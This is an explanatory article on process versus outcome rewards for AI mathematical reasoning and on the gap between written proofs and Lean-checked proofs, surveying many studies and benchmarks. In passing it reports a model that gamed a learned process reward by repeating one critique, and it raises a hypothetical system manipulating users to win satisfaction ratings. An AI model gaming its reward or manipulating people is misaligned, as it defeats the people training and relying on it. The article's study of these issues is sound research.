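Researchers call the last stage best-of-n selection, where n is the number of solutions to choose from. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores to get one score for a whole solution. This slightly favours short solutions, since five steps that each score 0.98 give 0.90, while twenty such steps give 0.67. Using the lowest step score instead made little difference.

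The training set contained about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Because human labels are expensive, the researchers mostly asked for labels on solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their latest reward model. Nearly all of these solutions contained a mistake that the reward model had missed. The researchers collected the labels in ten rounds and retrained the reward model between rounds. Only about 14% of the labelled solutions ended in the right answer.

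An outcome reward model learns from one label per solution, and a program can produce that label at almost no cost by comparing the final answer with the correct one.

### A right answer with a wrong step

Suppose the problem is to find the area of a square with a perimeter of 16 cm, and a solver writes this invented solution:

1. The four sides are equal, so each side is 16 ÷ 4 = 4 cm.
2. The area of a square is four times its side.
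3. The area is therefore 4 × 4 = 16 cm².

The answer is right, but the rule in step 2 is false. It works only because this side happens to be 4 cm long.

| | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Training label | Whole solution right | Step 1 right, step 2 wrong |
| Possible score for this solution | 0.95 | 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.04 |
| Possible score for a sound solution | 0.95 | 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.93 |

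Choosing the flawed solution doesn't reduce accuracy on this problem. But an outcome reward model that has learned to score step 2 highly may later select 20 cm² as the area of a square with 5 cm sides. Step labels can therefore improve the choice of final answers, even though they are about the reasoning.

Answer labels also mark many good steps as bad, because a reward based only on the final answer treats all the steps in a solution alike. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and found that 18.2% of steps were wrong in solutions with right answers, while 49.9% were correct in solutions with wrong answers.

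### The 2023 comparison

Lightman and colleagues tested three ways of choosing among the same solutions to 500 problems. The simplest, majority voting, picks the most common final answer.

| Method of choosing | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | 391 | 78.2% |
| Outcome reward model | 362 | 72.4% |
| Majority vote | 348 | 69.6% |

The process model's lead grew as the number of solutions increased. It also held on 234 questions from recent American school examinations and mathematics competitions, which couldn't have been in the models' training data. With 100 solutions to choose from per question, the process model got 72.9% right, the outcome model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

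The two reward models were trained on very different data, though. The process model's training set consisted mostly of convincing wrong solutions. The outcome model's set contained 100 randomly chosen solutions per problem, was about ten times as large, and shared no solutions with the process model's set. Training the outcome model on the step-labelled solutions alone would also have been a poor test, because so few of them had right answers. Lightman and colleagues tried adding random solutions to that set, but this didn't improve the outcome model. The difference of 5.8 points could therefore come from the step labels, the choice of solutions to label, or both.

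They ran a smaller experiment to separate these causes. The small models had about 200 times less pre-training compute than GPT-4, and the large process reward model stood in for the human labellers. The researchers trained three kinds of small reward model on identical solutions:

- one learned from the large model's step labels, up to the first mistake;
- one learned only whether the large model had found any mistake in the solution;
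- one learned only whether the final answer matched the key.

The step-trained model was the best at choosing solutions at every training set size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Its advantage over the second model must come from training on where the first mistake was, because the same labeller judged the same solutions for both. The second model beat the third, whose training included some right answers reached by faulty reasoning.

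This is good evidence that the location of a mistake is useful information, but weaker evidence about human labels, because the labeller was a model that makes its own mistakes. For example, the large reward model accepted a count of five ways to exchange balls of the same colour when there were ten. In the small experiment, labels on convincing wrong solutions were also about 2.6 times as efficient as labels on random ones, so the choice of solutions probably contributed to the large result.

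### Was the tax negative?

OpenAI claimed a negative tax only for mathematics. Like Lightman and colleagues, it said that nobody knew how far the result would extend to other subjects.

The claim of a negative tax holds if the solver and the reward model count as a single system. That system got 72.4% of the problems right with the outcome model and 78.2% with the process model, a tax of −5.8 points. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the relative improvement at about 8% and estimates that achieving it through more training alone would take roughly eight times the compute.

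But measuring the legibility tax means comparing two solvers, and this experiment had only one, so it can't show whether a solver would lose accuracy by learning to write steps that people approve of. The researchers deliberately left training the solver for later work.

They also graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers. The process model presumably chose solutions with fewer wrong steps, but they didn't measure this. So the experiment shows that a method that ought to improve checkability increased accuracy, but not how much checkability improved.

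The labels were a large development tax, in Leike's terms, because people had to read tens of thousands of solutions, while a program could grade the outcome model's training data. Lightman and colleagues reply that this advantage depends on having an answer key. Without one, a person has to look for a mistake before calling a solution wrong, so labelling the whole solution takes about as much work as finding its first wrong step. This is a good reply for proofs, but the problems in the experiment had answer keys.

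Some readers of OpenAI's announcement doubted that the result had much to do with alignment, and one asked what an unaligned chain of thought would look like in a mathematics problem. In the paper, an aligned chain of thought is one that follows steps people endorse. By that standard, the false rule about squares is a harmless case of a solver being rewarded for reasoning that nobody would endorse. Another reader found the arguments for a negative tax compelling, but objected that the experiments measured only capability and that the link to safety was an analogy. The objection seems right, because the solver had no incentive to mislead the reward model, and nobody tested what would happen if it had one.

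A third reader sarcastically expressed astonishment that better data from more laborious human feedback had produced a better result. The small experiment supports this explanation, since the step labels helped by providing more information. That doesn't refute the claim of a negative tax, because a method can be both safer and more accurate if somebody does the work of getting better information.

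### Choosing among a reasoning model's answers

The 2023 solver often made mistakes that a good selector could avoid, and the process reward model beat majority voting by 8.6 points. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models trained mainly with rewards for right answers. With 64 attempts per problem, a process reward model with 72 billion parameters did exactly as well as majority voting for both solvers on all three competition tests.

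The tests were small, and one problem on the AIME is worth 3.3 points, so modest differences could have gone unnoticed. The reward model was also worse than the solvers at finding the first mistake in a solution. It scored 78.3 out of 100 on a benchmark of this skill, compared with 83.5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 83.7 for QwQ-32B, so a stronger reward model might still have helped.

Feng and colleagues therefore had each solver score its own attempts. With 64 attempts, self-scoring raised QwQ-32B's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 76.7% to 80.0%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 76.7% to 83.3%. But it was a poor way to decide which solutions to trust. On one hard problem, QwQ-32B judged 55 of its 64 solutions correct when only two were. Best-of-n selection only requires a good ranking, but a verifier that people rely on must also reject every solution when none is right.

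### When step ratings train the solver

Uesato and colleagues had already used step ratings to train a solver in 2022. They worked with GSM8K, the grade-school set from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, whose problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A model with 70 billion parameters first learned to imitate solutions written by people. The researchers then trained it further in three ways. In each, the model generated many attempts and learned to imitate the ones that passed a filter:

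- The answer-only filter kept solutions with the right final answer.
- The outcome filter kept the solution that an outcome reward model scored highest out of 96.
- The process filter worked one step at a time. The model wrote 96 versions of the next step, kept the one that a process reward model scored highest, and continued from there.

| Further training | Error with one attempt | Error with majority vote | Error when a reward model helps choose |
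|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 22.3% | 14.1% |
| Answer-only filter | 35.0% | 20.2% | 14.2% |
| Outcome filter | 31.2% | 17.8% | 12.7% |
| Process filter | 34.4% | 17.6% | 12.9% |

This is much closer to the comparison needed to measure the legibility tax. The solver trained on step ratings was more accurate than the answer-only solver by 0.6, 2.6 and 1.3 points, so the tax was slightly negative. But the outcome filter did about as well as the process filter, and did better with a single attempt.

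The two reward models may have been more alike than expected, given that one was trained on answer labels and the other on step labels. The outcome model's scores agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising correct steps was easier for it than working out the answer. The process model started from the outcome model's weights and was trained on only 1,560 labelled solutions. Lightman and colleagues think this small number of labels explains why rating steps helped so little in 2022.

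In a separate comparison, two solvers differed much more in their reasoning errors than in their final-answer errors. One saw only five worked examples and then trained on right answers. The other learned by imitating people's solutions. With majority voting, their final-answer error rates were 23.5% and 22.3%. Among solutions with right answers, 19.8% of the first solver's contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. In one such solution, the first solver wrote that there are "2 days in a day" but still calculated the right number of face masks.

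The two solvers therefore gave both a right answer and sound reasoning on about 61% and 69% of all problems. They differed by about one percentage point when only answers counted, but by seven or eight when every step also had to be right. These figures are rough because the raters who checked the steps often disagreed. The first solver's rate of faulty reasoning was 7.9% if a step counted as wrong only when both raters said so, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

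The step rewards seem to have contributed little to this improvement. Among solvers that started by imitating people's worked solutions, and with a reward model helping to choose the solution, answer-only training left wrong steps in 3.7% of right-answer solutions, and training on step ratings left them in 3.8%. Without that start, answer-only training left the rate at 12.4%, even with a reward model helping to choose. Training against the outcome reward model reduced it to 5.5%.

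Sound reasoning also made it easier to tell when the system should abstain. When it could decline 30% of the problems, its error rate on the rest fell by a factor of five if the solver had learned from worked solutions and by a factor of three if it had learned from answers. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the reward model can judge its confidence better when the steps are reliable, but they didn't test this explanation.

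They also warn that mathematics is a favourable case, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers indirectly rewards good steps. A system trained to get high satisfaction ratings from users might do better by manipulating them. Requiring acceptable steps could then lower its measured performance much more than in mathematics, although the lost performance might not be worth having.

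### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards

DeepSeek tried step rewards early in its work on R1 and abandoned them. *DeepSeek-R1* gave three reasons in January 2025. First, a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, the solver learns to exploit a learned reward model, and retraining that model takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

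The last problem didn't arise for Lightman and colleagues, whose solver never trained against the reward model. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes it in a model trained to write critiques. The process reward measured how closely the model's critiques matched human-written ones. Late in training, this reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell, because the model had learned to repeat the same critique.

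DeepSeek still found process reward models good at ranking finished solutions. For training, it judged the benefit too small to justify the extra computing power, but it gave no figures and noted that its failure doesn't prove the method can't work. It also found that small models gained little from answer-only training, so its experience may apply more to large solvers, which can already learn well from rewards for the final answer alone.

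Other developers may have decided differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says OpenAI is believed to have used process reward models to train its o1 and o3 reasoning models. This is an inference from OpenAI's earlier research, as the company hasn't published how it trained them.

### Whether answers contain enough information

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, proves that outcome supervision, which gives only one reward per attempt, needs no more data than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. The proof assumes that the training data adequately cover the situations a good solver would encounter. The paper concludes that any gap seen in experiments probably comes from the training algorithms, not from outcome supervision being inherently harder to learn from.

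The theorem rules out an exponential disadvantage, but a polynomial one can still matter. With 20 steps, the disadvantage would be a factor of 20 if it equaled the number of steps, and 400 if it equaled the square of that number. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a particular training method will use the data efficiently, or that a weak solver will produce enough good attempts to learn from.

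Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also show how to get step rewards without step labels, if the learner can sample continuations or consult a verifier. The reward for a step is its advantage, which is how much the step changes the expected final result. If a solver succeeds 40% of the time from some point and 70% of the time after taking a certain step, that step has an advantage of 0.3.

This kind of step reward measures something different from what Lightman and colleagues' labellers judged. In the invented solution, the false rule about squares leads to the right answer, so its advantage could well be positive, even though a person would mark it wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* likewise defines a step's score as the chance of reaching the right answer. Researchers call both kinds "process reward models", but only the kind trained on human judgements directly rewards reasoning that a reader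 can check. The other kind could make a solver more accurate without making its solutions more checkable.

### Newer comparisons

The most direct recent test, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), trained a very small solver, with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K and varied only the reward between runs. The process reward was the share of the solver's steps whose calculations matched those in a reference solution, minus a penalty for writing far too many steps. Some versions combined this with a reward for the right answer.

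| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Right answers | Valid reasoning, 45 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% | – |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% | – |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% | 40% |

Rewarding steps alone gave a tax of about −10 points, a larger gain than in any of the earlier comparisons, but it also produced the least valid reasoning. The solutions were long and sometimes contradicted themselves, which is unsurprising because the reward checked the numbers but not the logic connecting them. Palandye and colleagues write in their abstract that this process-only training improved the validity of steps, but their results show the reverse.

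The mixture with 90% of the weight on steps was about 7 points more accurate than answer-only training, and its reasoning was valid on 27 of the 45 problems instead of 18. But with only 10% of the weight on steps, accuracy fell about 4 points below answer-only training, so the sign of the tax depended on how the researchers mixed the rewards. The process reward also used a full reference solution, which gives a weak solver much more help than an answer key. A stronger solver would probably gain less from it.

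*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on harder problems. Its reward model scored each whole solution against a checklist written for that problem, so there was no need to define a step. On all four mathematics tests, the resulting solver outperformed one trained only on answers. The share of 2024 AIME problems that the rubric-trained model solved with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

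That measure is generous, since a user rarely gets 1,024 attempts or a perfect way to pick out a sound solution. But it suggests that the solver had learned to reach more answers through valid reasoning. Miracle steps, where a solution states the right result without deriving it, became 71% less common.

Memorised answers may explain many miracle steps. Mang and colleagues asked the answer-only solver for answers without any reasoning. The right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates on 83% of the problems where it had written a miracle step, compared with 63% for other kinds of faulty reasoning. An answer-only reward encourages such recall as much as it encourages real derivation.

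Larger models also reached right answers through faulty reasoning in 2025. Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems for which all of their small solver's correct answers had come from faulty reasoning. GPT-5 gave 29 right answers, four of them with faulty reasoning, and o4-mini gave 25, 12 of them with faulty reasoning. The choice of problems inflates these rates, but a checker that looks only at answers would have accepted all 16 faulty solutions.

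On some tasks, answer-only training can make a solver worse than it was before training. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found this for abductive problems, in which a model has to infer an explanation from what it observes. Basing 20% of the reward on matching the expected steps restored the lost performance. The study's main tests count an attempt as successful only if both its steps and its answer are right, so part of the recovery may come from rewarding what the tests measured.

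*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains a reward model on a small number of step labels and many answer labels. The model tracks whether each new step breaks valid reasoning or repairs broken reasoning, so the label on the final answer also provides information about the steps before it. It worked better than other process reward models, both for choosing solutions and for training solvers. A negative tax would require solvers trained this way to beat solvers trained only on answers, which this comparison doesn't show.

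### Grading whole proofs

Step or solution ratings are most useful where there is no final answer to reward. Shao and colleagues trained a solver using their learned proof grader's scores as the reward. The solver had to write a proof and then assess it. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward, and the accuracy of the assessment made up 24%. The solver could earn something by reporting a flaw, but it earned most by finding and fixing it first. Before this training, the solver tended to declare its proofs correct even when the separate grader easily found mistakes.

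For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then used the criticisms to rewrite the best proofs, for up to 16 rounds or until one passed every check. Human experts graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

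The system clearly could perform very well while being required to produce checkable proofs, but there was no matched solver without that requirement, so we can't calculate a tax from these results. The results also required thousands of checks per problem. At that level of effort, the system seems to have judged its own proofs fairly reliably. The problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks, and on the others it typically identified the real gaps in its proofs.

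Human experts had to grade proofs to get this system started. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with the proof-checking program Lean. A model wrote each step of a proof twice, once in ordinary language and once in Lean, without seeing Lean's output. If a Lean step failed, the matching ordinary-language step and every step after it received a negative label. A second model tried to discard failures due only to Lean's syntax. This produced 152,005 step labels on 10,634 proofs without any human labelling.

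The researchers then trained a verifier with 4 billion parameters to read only the ordinary-language proofs. On 200 new proofs, it labelled every step correctly 74.7% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the same model trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels. It also did better on three of four outside tests, but the model trained on human labels scored 8 points higher on a test made up mostly of short solutions with final answers.

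In this study, training a model to solve problems didn't make it a better judge. Answer-only training made the model much better at solving problems, but no better at labelling proofs and slightly worse on all four outside tests. Feng and colleagues had seen problem-solving and step-judging improve together under answer-only training. Their model started with little training in reasoning, while Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' model could already reason at length, so it may already have made the easy gains in judgement.

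Better labelling improved selection only slightly. Given 16 proofs of an olympiad-level problem, the new verifier chose a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the verifier trained on human labels and 32.4% for a random choice. The verifier trained on human labels accepted about 79% of the proofs, although only 30% were correct.

The automatic labels are also less reliable when they are negative. Claude Opus 5, acting as a blind judge, disputed only one of 52 proofs that the method had labelled correct. But in the two most common classes of mathematical error, it judged 26 of 60 steps labelled wrong to be sound. Many of these were probably valid steps that the model had failed to express in Lean. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest using their verifiers to train solvers, but haven't yet tried this. If the verifiers have learned from these false alarms, a solver might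 learn to avoid valid steps that are hard to write in Lean, and so lose accuracy.

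## The gap between informal solutions and machine-checked proofs

Expressing a whole proof in Lean is harder than expressing a single step. In several tests from 2025 and the first half of 2026, models that wrote good proofs in ordinary language produced almost none that Lean would accept. On at least one graduate-level test, newer models can produce proofs that Lean accepts.

### What Lean checks

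Lean is a programming language in which people state theorems and prove them. This example proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The top line is the statement. It introduces two whole numbers, a and b, names the assumptions that they are even, and ends with the claim to prove. The three lines below it are the proof script, made up of commands called tactics. They match an informal proof line by line:

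| Lean | Informal proof |
|---|---|
| `obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha` | Since a is even, a = m + m for some whole number m. |
| `obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb` | In the same way, b = n + n. |
| `exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩` | So a + b = (m + n) + (m + n), which is even. |

After each tactic, Lean displays the facts available so far and the remaining goal. The last line supplies m + n as the number that gives a + b when added to itself. It then uses `omega`, a tactic for simple equations and inequalities in whole numbers, to do the arithmetic.

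Nobody has to trust the tactics, because they generate a much more detailed proof in Lean's basic logic, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference in that proof. A faulty tactic can waste an author's time, but the kernel should reject any invalid proof the tactic generates.

In Lean, an author can write "sorry" in place of any part of a proof. Lean then treats that part as proved and issues a warning, so people can test the rest of an unfinished proof. Benchmarks set problems by giving the model a statement followed by "sorry", which it must replace with a complete proof. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a test of advanced undergraduate and graduate mathematics, checks the unproved assumptions behind each submission and gives zero to any proof that still depends on a "sorry".

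The definition of "even" in the example comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Jiang, He and colleagues (2025) report in *FATE* that Mathlib has more than 1.7 million lines by over 550 contributors. To use one of its theorems, someone writing a proof needs the exact name and has to supply the assumptions in the form the library requires.

### What a written proof can leave out

The proof about even numbers is about as long in Lean as in English, but harder proofs are usually longer in Lean. One problem in *ProofBench* is to find a bounded, continuous function f on the positive numbers that tends to 0 as x grows, but for which the integral of |f|ᵖ is infinite for every p > 0. A short written answer is f(x) = 1/log(x + 2), which works because the logarithm grows more slowly than any positive power of x.

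A model's Lean proof of this runs to 66 lines. Six of them show that f is continuous and another six that it is bounded. The proof that the integral is infinite takes 42 lines, mainly because the remark about slow growth has to become an explicit inequality:

(log(x + 2))ᵖ ≤ (2p)ᵖ √(x + 2) ≤ (2p)ᵖ x  for x > 2

It follows that f(x)ᵖ is at least 1/x divided by a constant, and the integral of 1/x from 2 onwards is infinite.

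Lean also requires assumptions that mathematicians leave unstated. *MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 problems in mathematical analysis, the study of limits and continuity. One asks for a proof that, in certain spaces, a closed convex set always contains a point nearest to any given point. The written problem omits the assumption that the set contains at least one point, but the Lean statement must include it because the claim is false for an empty set.

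Lean also requires the types of numbers to match. A measure, which generalises length and area, can be infinite, so Lean gives its values a different type from ordinary real numbers. A reader moves between the two without noticing, but Lean rejects a proof that mixes them unless the author converts one into the other.

### Two losses between an answer and a Lean proof

Suppose a solver gives the right answer to a share A of problems, a valid written proof for a share W, and a proof that Lean accepts for a share L. Then

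A − L = (A − W) + (W − L)

A − W is the proof loss, which comes from right answers with invalid reasoning. W − L is the formalisation loss, which comes from valid written proofs that the solver can't turn into Lean. A study that compares answers with Lean proofs measures only the sum of the two losses.

The formalisation loss can in principle be negative, because writing Lean can expose a mistake. Jiang and colleagues describe a problem about a group with 1,785 elements in which DeepSeek-R1 left some elements out of its count. It found the omission only when it tried to write the count in Lean, and then corrected the argument.

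### From right answers to valid proofs

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) measured the proof loss most directly in *The Open Proof Corpus*. They took 112 competition problems with known final answers, kept only solutions that reached the right answer, and had people grade the reasoning. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%, so two strong models from the same period can differ a lot in how often their reasoning supports their answers.

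The graders had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of selection for it. About 10% of the proofs in the whole corpus had two graders, who agreed 90.4% of the time. If each grader errs independently with probability p, two graders agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², which makes p about 5%. Most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, so the true losses are probably a little larger than the measured ones.

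*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested 11 models on the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, giving each model four attempts per problem. Human experts graded the proofs. The best model averaged 12.6 out of 42 points, and seven of the 11 averaged 2.0 or less, although leading models were matching top students on competitions that ask only for answers. This contrast overstates how much accuracy models lose when they have to write proofs, because the olympiad problems are also harder.

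Two of the recurring mistakes look like side effects of training on answers alone. Developers often tell models to put their final answer in a box so that a program can find it, and many models did this even when the problem asked for a proof. In one case, the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfied a condition, then boxed only the number 2. Models also tended to check a pattern in a few small cases and assert that it always held, which can be a good way to guess an answer but doesn't prove it.

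The accuracy lost by requiring proofs seems to have shrunk quickly. Later in 2025, with heavy checking, Shao and colleagues' system wrote valid proofs for most of the problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

### From valid proofs to Lean

Measuring the formalisation loss requires written proofs and Lean proofs of the same problems, preferably from the same model. Pu and colleagues gave models each problem in both forms. Half the problems came from undergraduate textbooks and half from doctoral qualifying examinations. GPT-5.5 graded the written proofs.

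Jiang and colleagues used 200 algebra problems, split into FATE-H (advanced courses) and FATE-X (doctoral examinations and beyond). The models they examined produced a written proof before the Lean version, so mathematicians could grade the written proof separately.

| Problems, 100 in each set | Model | Valid written proofs, one attempt | Problems proved in Lean | Lean attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
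| Undergraduate analysis | GLM-5.1 | 90% | 1% | 32 |
| Doctoral analysis | GLM-5.1 | 75% | 0% | 32 |
| Undergraduate analysis | DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 85% | 7% | 32 |
| Doctoral analysis | DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 66% | 2% | 32 |
| FATE-H | DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 0% | 64 |
| FATE-X | DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 0% | 64 |
| FATE-H | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 39% | 3% | 64 |
| FATE-X | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 9% | 0% | 64 |

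DeepSeek-R1's written proofs were roughly as good as those of specialists working under time limits. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in algebra, with about half an hour per problem, solved 73% of their FATE-H problems and 21% of their FATE-X problems. But R1 proved none of the problems from either set in Lean.

*QuantumLean-Bench* (2026) found a smaller gap on 932 problems in quantum physics, computing and related fields. GPT-5.4 earned full marks on 96.1% of them in ordinary language and 36.1% in Lean. The benchmark scores each response 0, 1 or 2, which is more generous than Lean's pass-or-fail check. The model's average formal score was 62.1% of the maximum, so if "full marks" means a score of 2, about 52% of its formal responses received partial credit.

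Dekoninck and colleagues compared models on Putnam competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working in ordinary language, solved four times as many as Goedel-Prover-V2, the best formal prover in the comparison, solved in Lean. The researchers gave Gemini the final answer wherever the Lean statement contained it, a sensible precaution because finding the answer can be the hardest part of a problem.

In *Discover and Prove*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested a system on problems where it had to find the answer before proving it, a setting they call Hard Mode. GPT-OSS-120B, checking and revising its own work, found the right answer to 86% of 340 Putnam problems. Goedel-Prover-V2 then had 32 attempts to prove each answer in Lean, and the combined system succeeded on 19 of the 340 problems, or 5.6%.

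This 80-point difference includes both losses. If between 8% and 30% of the right answers lacked a valid proof, as in Dekoninck and colleagues' test, then 60% to 79% of the problems would have had a valid written solution. Formalisation would then account for 55 to 74 of the 80 points. This estimate is rough because the 8% and 30% figures come from other models and problems. Goedel-Prover-V2 also received only the answer, without GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, so it may have failed on some problems because it could not find an argument at all.

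*MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) also compares answers with Lean proofs. GPT-5.4 answered 64.2% of its direct questions correctly but proved only 10.6% of the problems in Lean. The direct questions (apparently 81) covered only part of the problem set, so even the sum of the two losses is uncertain.

### Why Lean rejected the proofs

Jiang and colleagues' experts examined Lean attempts on FATE-H that followed a correct written proof, so the errors they found did not start in the written proof. There were several kinds of error, often in the same attempt.

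| Error | DeepSeek-R1, 71 attempts | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 39 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or misused library results | 70 | 35 |
| Mistakes in Lean's syntax, types or proof structure | 70 | 36 |
| Lean code that departed from the written proof | 0 | 3 |

The models almost always tried to formalise the argument they had just written. They failed because they weren't proficient enough with the library and the language.

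Mathlib's theorem names follow conventions, so a model can guess a plausible name for a theorem that isn't in the library. Sometimes the theorem exists, but the model leaves out part of its full name. A slightly wrong name does little harm in an informal proof, because the reader knows which result the author means.

Unfinished steps were the other main cause of failure on Pu and colleagues' analysis problems. Some models inserted the placeholder "sorry" at the difficult point. Others used a tactic that couldn't prove the step, such as one for linear inequalities when the inequality wasn't linear. Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures on the doctoral problems were mostly of this kind.

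Lean's library, Mathlib, can also lack material that a written proof would cite. Yuan and colleagues left 23 of their 321 problems without a Lean statement because Mathlib didn't yet contain what they needed. In FATE-X, 38% of the problems require new definitions, and the models rarely proved helpful facts about those definitions before using them. According to Vals AI, a system called Aristotle wrote about 450 lines of supporting theory for one algebraic geometry problem before reaching the theorem.

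Small failures add up over a long proof. In *ProofGap*, Xie, Hui and colleagues (2026) split textbook solutions in analysis into single steps and asked models to prove either one step or the whole exercise. With eight attempts at each, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 both proved 88% of 280 sampled steps, but only 21% and 14%, respectively, of the exercises those steps came from.

An exercise in the full collection has about nine steps on average. If each step independently had an 88% chance of success, all nine would succeed about 32% of the time, so compounding accounts for much of the difference but probably not all of it. When proving a whole exercise, the model also had to work out the intermediate results that the benchmark supplied for single steps, and fit a much longer proof within the same limit of 8,192 tokens.

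### Graders, attempts and tools

A lenient grader of informal proofs would make the formalisation loss look larger than it is. When Petrov and colleagues let models grade the olympiad proofs, o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while human experts had given them 0.9. Model graders have since improved, and in Dekoninck and colleagues' tests GPT-5 judged 90.8% of proofs correctly, about as well as the human graders. But Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, still describe expert inspection as the main way to verify such proofs. Their own grading method had only 14% less error than the best earlier method.

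Lenient grading is unlikely to explain the results for GLM-5.1. Even if half of the written proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted were wrong, GLM-5.1 would still have 45 valid proofs on the undergraduate problems and about 37 on the doctoral ones. In Lean, it had one on the undergraduate problems and none on the doctoral ones. FATE, which used human graders, shows a gap of similar size.

The number of attempts biases the comparison in the other direction, in favor of Lean, because GLM-5.1 had one attempt at each written proof and 32 at each Lean proof. Extra attempts help considerably. In Pu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 proved 6.5% of the undergraduate problems in Lean with one attempt and 16% with eight. With equal attempts, the gaps in the table would be at least as large.

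Multiple attempts are less of a problem for someone who wants a Lean proof, though, because Lean identifies the successful attempt. Pass@32 is therefore also the share of problems for which that person gets an accepted proof. Someone with 32 informal proofs still has to work out which are valid.

The lack of tools is a more serious objection. The models in these two benchmarks had to write each Lean proof in one go, without searching Mathlib or seeing Lean's error messages. Hardly anybody writes Lean this way. Even Pu and colleagues' experts relied on error messages just to state the problems correctly. The near-zero scores therefore measure how well the models could write Lean without this help, and probably understate what they could have done with ordinary tools.

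### Formal scores in autumn 2026

*ProofBench* gives models up to 40 turns to search Mathlib, run Lean code and read the errors before submitting a proof. As of 29 October 2026, four systems had proved all 100 problems in its private test set.

| System | Problems proved |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, AlephProver | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5 | 99% |
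| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% |
| GLM 5.3 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 26% |

AlephProver is a specialised formal system, but the other leaders are general-purpose models. Their high scores are recent. In March 2026, *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reported a best score of 33.5%, by Claude Opus 4.5, on an earlier version of the benchmark. Vals AI warns against comparing scores across versions, but scores on the current version also rise steeply, from 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 99% for Gemini 4 Argon.

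The test set-up matters almost as much as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol proved 83% of the problems in *ProofBench* but only 21% of the exercises in Xie and colleagues' test, although those come from an undergraduate collection. It used about 1.26 million tokens per problem in *ProofBench*, compared with about 66,000 for the eight attempts of 8,192 tokens in Xie and colleagues' test. Scores near the bottom of the table can also mislead. Nearly all the proofs DeepSeek V4 submitted were correct, but it scored only 16% because it usually ran out of turns before submitting one.

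The top four systems produced formal proofs for all of these problems, so their formalisation loss here can't be positive, because an informal success rate can't exceed 100%. The result may not extend to the rest of mathematics. Ravi and colleagues chose problems that people could state and prove with the existing library, which excludes the fields where missing material causes the most trouble. The perfect scores also can't be used to measure differences on harder problems.

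### A missing skill or a cost of training

The studies above mostly compare one model's performance on two tasks instead of comparing two differently trained solvers, so a formalisation loss is not a legibility tax. A model can do badly at Lean simply because it has had little practice. GLM-5.1's 90 valid written proofs show that it could do the mathematics, and its Lean score is not evidence that learning Lean would have made it worse at mathematics.

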